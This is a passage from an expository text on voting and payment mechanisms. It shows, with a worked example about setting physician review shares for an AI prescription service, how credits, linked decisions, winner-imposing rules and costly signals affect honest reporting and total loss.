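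Pivotal payments may work better for choosing a level, such as a review share, than for a yes-or-no decision. Homma and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Healy in which groups of five chose how much of a public good to provide. Pivotal-type payments were the most efficient of the five methods tested. In an experiment by Cason and colleagues, people were more likely to choose the safest strategy under a related scheme that had no bad equilibria.

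The shape of the parties' losses may help explain this. If each party's loss is the square of its distance from the outcome, the average minimizes their total loss, and pivotal payments make it strategyproof. In the prescription example, an honest regulator has a loss of 1,600 and pays 800, for a total of 2,400. If it reports 90 instead of 80, its total rises to about 2,433. Every lie that moves the average now raises the liar's total, so people should find it easier to learn that honesty is in their interest. But smooth losses like these also make small bribes profitable, as Schummer showed, so a designer can't count on them to solve both problems.

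### Vote credits over several decisions

Vote credits give each party the same budget and can't be spent on anything else, which avoids some of the objections to money. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) studied committees that make a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member has a fixed number of votes for the whole series and can save them for the decisions that matter most. Goeree and Zhang report that laboratory experiments confirmed the predicted gain over giving everyone one vote per decision. Credits achieve nothing when there is only one decision, because everyone spends the whole budget on it.

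Suppose the prescription service adds four kinds of medicine one after another, and the parties set a review share for each. Their peaks are always 10, 30 and 80, but their intensities vary. Each party has eight credits. For each medicine, the rule counts a party's report once for every credit the party spends on it, then takes the median. The table shows the outcomes if the parties spend credits in proportion to their intensities, so the numbers under each party are both its intensities and its credits.

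| Medicine | Developer | Users | Regulator | Outcome with credits | Total loss at 30 | Total loss with credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acne cream | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 130 | 90 |
| Hay fever tablets | 2 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Contraceptive pills | 1 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Sleeping pills | 1 | 1 | 5 | 80 | 270 | 120 |
| All four | 8 | 8 | 8 | | 560 | 370 |

The ordinary median would be 30 every time. Credits reduce the total loss by about a third. The regulator's loss falls from 400 to 170 and the developer's from 160 to 130, but the users' loss rises from 0 to 70, and credits don't compensate them for it as money would.

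The scheme isn't strategyproof either. If the others spend as in the table, the regulator needs only three credits to get its peak for sleeping pills. It can spend the other five on hay fever tablets, which it cares little about, and raise their review share to 80 as well. Its loss falls from 170 to 120, while the total loss rises from 370 to 520. But this is risky for the regulator. If the users moved one credit from contraceptive pills to sleeping pills, the vote on sleeping pills would tie. Under a convention of taking the lower middle report, the review share would be 30, and the regulator would lose 250 on the medicine that matters most to it.

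Credits can also run out. If a dangerous painkiller came up as an unexpected fifth medicine, a regulator that had spent all its credits would have no say over it. The designer could prevent this by letting the regulator set a minimum without spending credits.

Even honest spending shows only how much a party cares about one decision compared with another. A regulator that lost 5 per point on every medicine would spend two credits on each, and so would one that lost 1 per point. If one party has more at stake in every decision, the designer has to give it a larger budget, and then the parties will argue about the budgets.

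Quadratic voting can also use credits instead of money. If counting a report *n* times required *n*² credits, the regulator's honest pattern of 5, 1, 1 and 1 would use 28. Its trick of counting one report three times and another five times would use 34, so a budget of 28 would rule it out. But this rule rewards false identities, because ten votes use 100 credits from one account but only 10 when split across ten accounts.

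Parties must also be unable to sell their credits. Goeree and Zhang describe research that found that trading ordinary votes leads to dictatorship and does worse than majority rule. A developer could get around a ban on sales by giving a customer a discount in exchange for credits, just as it could use a discount to buy a false report under the median rule.

### Linking decisions

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein restrict a party's reports over a series of decisions. The designer estimates how often each party is likely to care strongly, and the party's reports must match that frequency. For the four medicines, the regulator would have to report an intensity of 5 once and 1 three times, but it could choose which medicine gets the 5.

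This stops the regulator's trick because the regulator can no longer split its credits into three and five. If it moved the 5 from sleeping pills to hay fever tablets, it would gain 50 but lose 250. The developer, however, could still gain by swapping its 4 and its 2. Acne cream would stay at 10 under the same convention for ties, and hay fever tablets would drop to 10, a gain of 40 for the developer.

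Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that such problems become negligible when the designer links enough similar, independent decisions. Four medicines are too few, and a service that made hundreds of comparable decisions would suit the method better. The designer would still need to know the right frequencies in advance. If new evidence showed that three of the four medicines were dangerous, the regulator would have to understate its concern about two of them. Decisions about one AI system may also not be independent, since the same fault could affect all four medicines.

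### Holding a party to its own report

A "winner-imposing" rule discourages lying by holding each party to the preference it reported. As Chan and colleagues explain, a rule that offers several versions of a service could require each party to use the version closest to its reported peak. A party that lied to attract a version to a false location might then have to use a version it didn't want.

This makes it easier to offer many versions. Fotakis and Tzamos added such a requirement to a lottery that chooses versions from the parties' reports, and proved that the resulting lottery is strategyproof on a line, with an approximation ratio of four times the number of versions. With four versions and 1,000 parties, the ratio is 16, compared with 1,000 for the strategyproof lottery that lets parties use any version.

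The idea can also help when companies share a minimum standard. Suppose three developers of prescription services each report the minimum review share they want, and the midpoint of the lowest and highest reports applies to all of them. Two developers want 10% and 30%, and the third wants 80%, perhaps because it already employs many physicians and its rivals don't. By reporting 100% instead of 80%, the third developer could raise the minimum from 45% to 55%.

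Now suppose each developer must also review at least the share it reported. To bring the common minimum 10 points closer to its peak, the third developer would have to review 20 points more of its own prescriptions than it wants to. It would gain from exaggerating only if it cared more than twice as much about the common minimum as about its own review share.

Developers can still exaggerate in the other direction. The developer that wants 10% could report 0% and lower the minimum from 45% to 40%. The rule can't hold it to that report, because reviewing no prescriptions would fall below the minimum. A regulator can exaggerate freely too, because it runs no service that its report could bind. The method also needs inspections to check that each developer does the review it promised.

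### Costly signals

Parties can also show how much they care by using up something valuable, such as staff time on detailed submissions or days spent at hearings. Like a payment, this can reveal intensity, because only a party with enough at stake will make that effort. But nobody receives the time, so it can't compensate the losers.

Suppose the regulator could move the outcome from 30 to 80 by signaling its intensity with wasted effort worth 100, the same as its pivotal payment in the earlier example. It would do so whenever its intensity was above 2, because the move would then reduce its own loss by more than 100. The others' losses would rise from 20 to 120, so total losses would be 220, including the wasted effort. At an intensity of 3, total losses at the median would be 170, so the signal would make the parties worse off overall. The signal reduces total losses only when the regulator's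 intensity is above 4.

Signals that take effort don't remove the advantage of wealth either. A large developer can pay lawyers to write a 400-page submission, while a patient may have to miss work to attend a hearing. AI weakens written signals further, because a thousand letters are no longer evidence that a thousand people each spent an evening writing.
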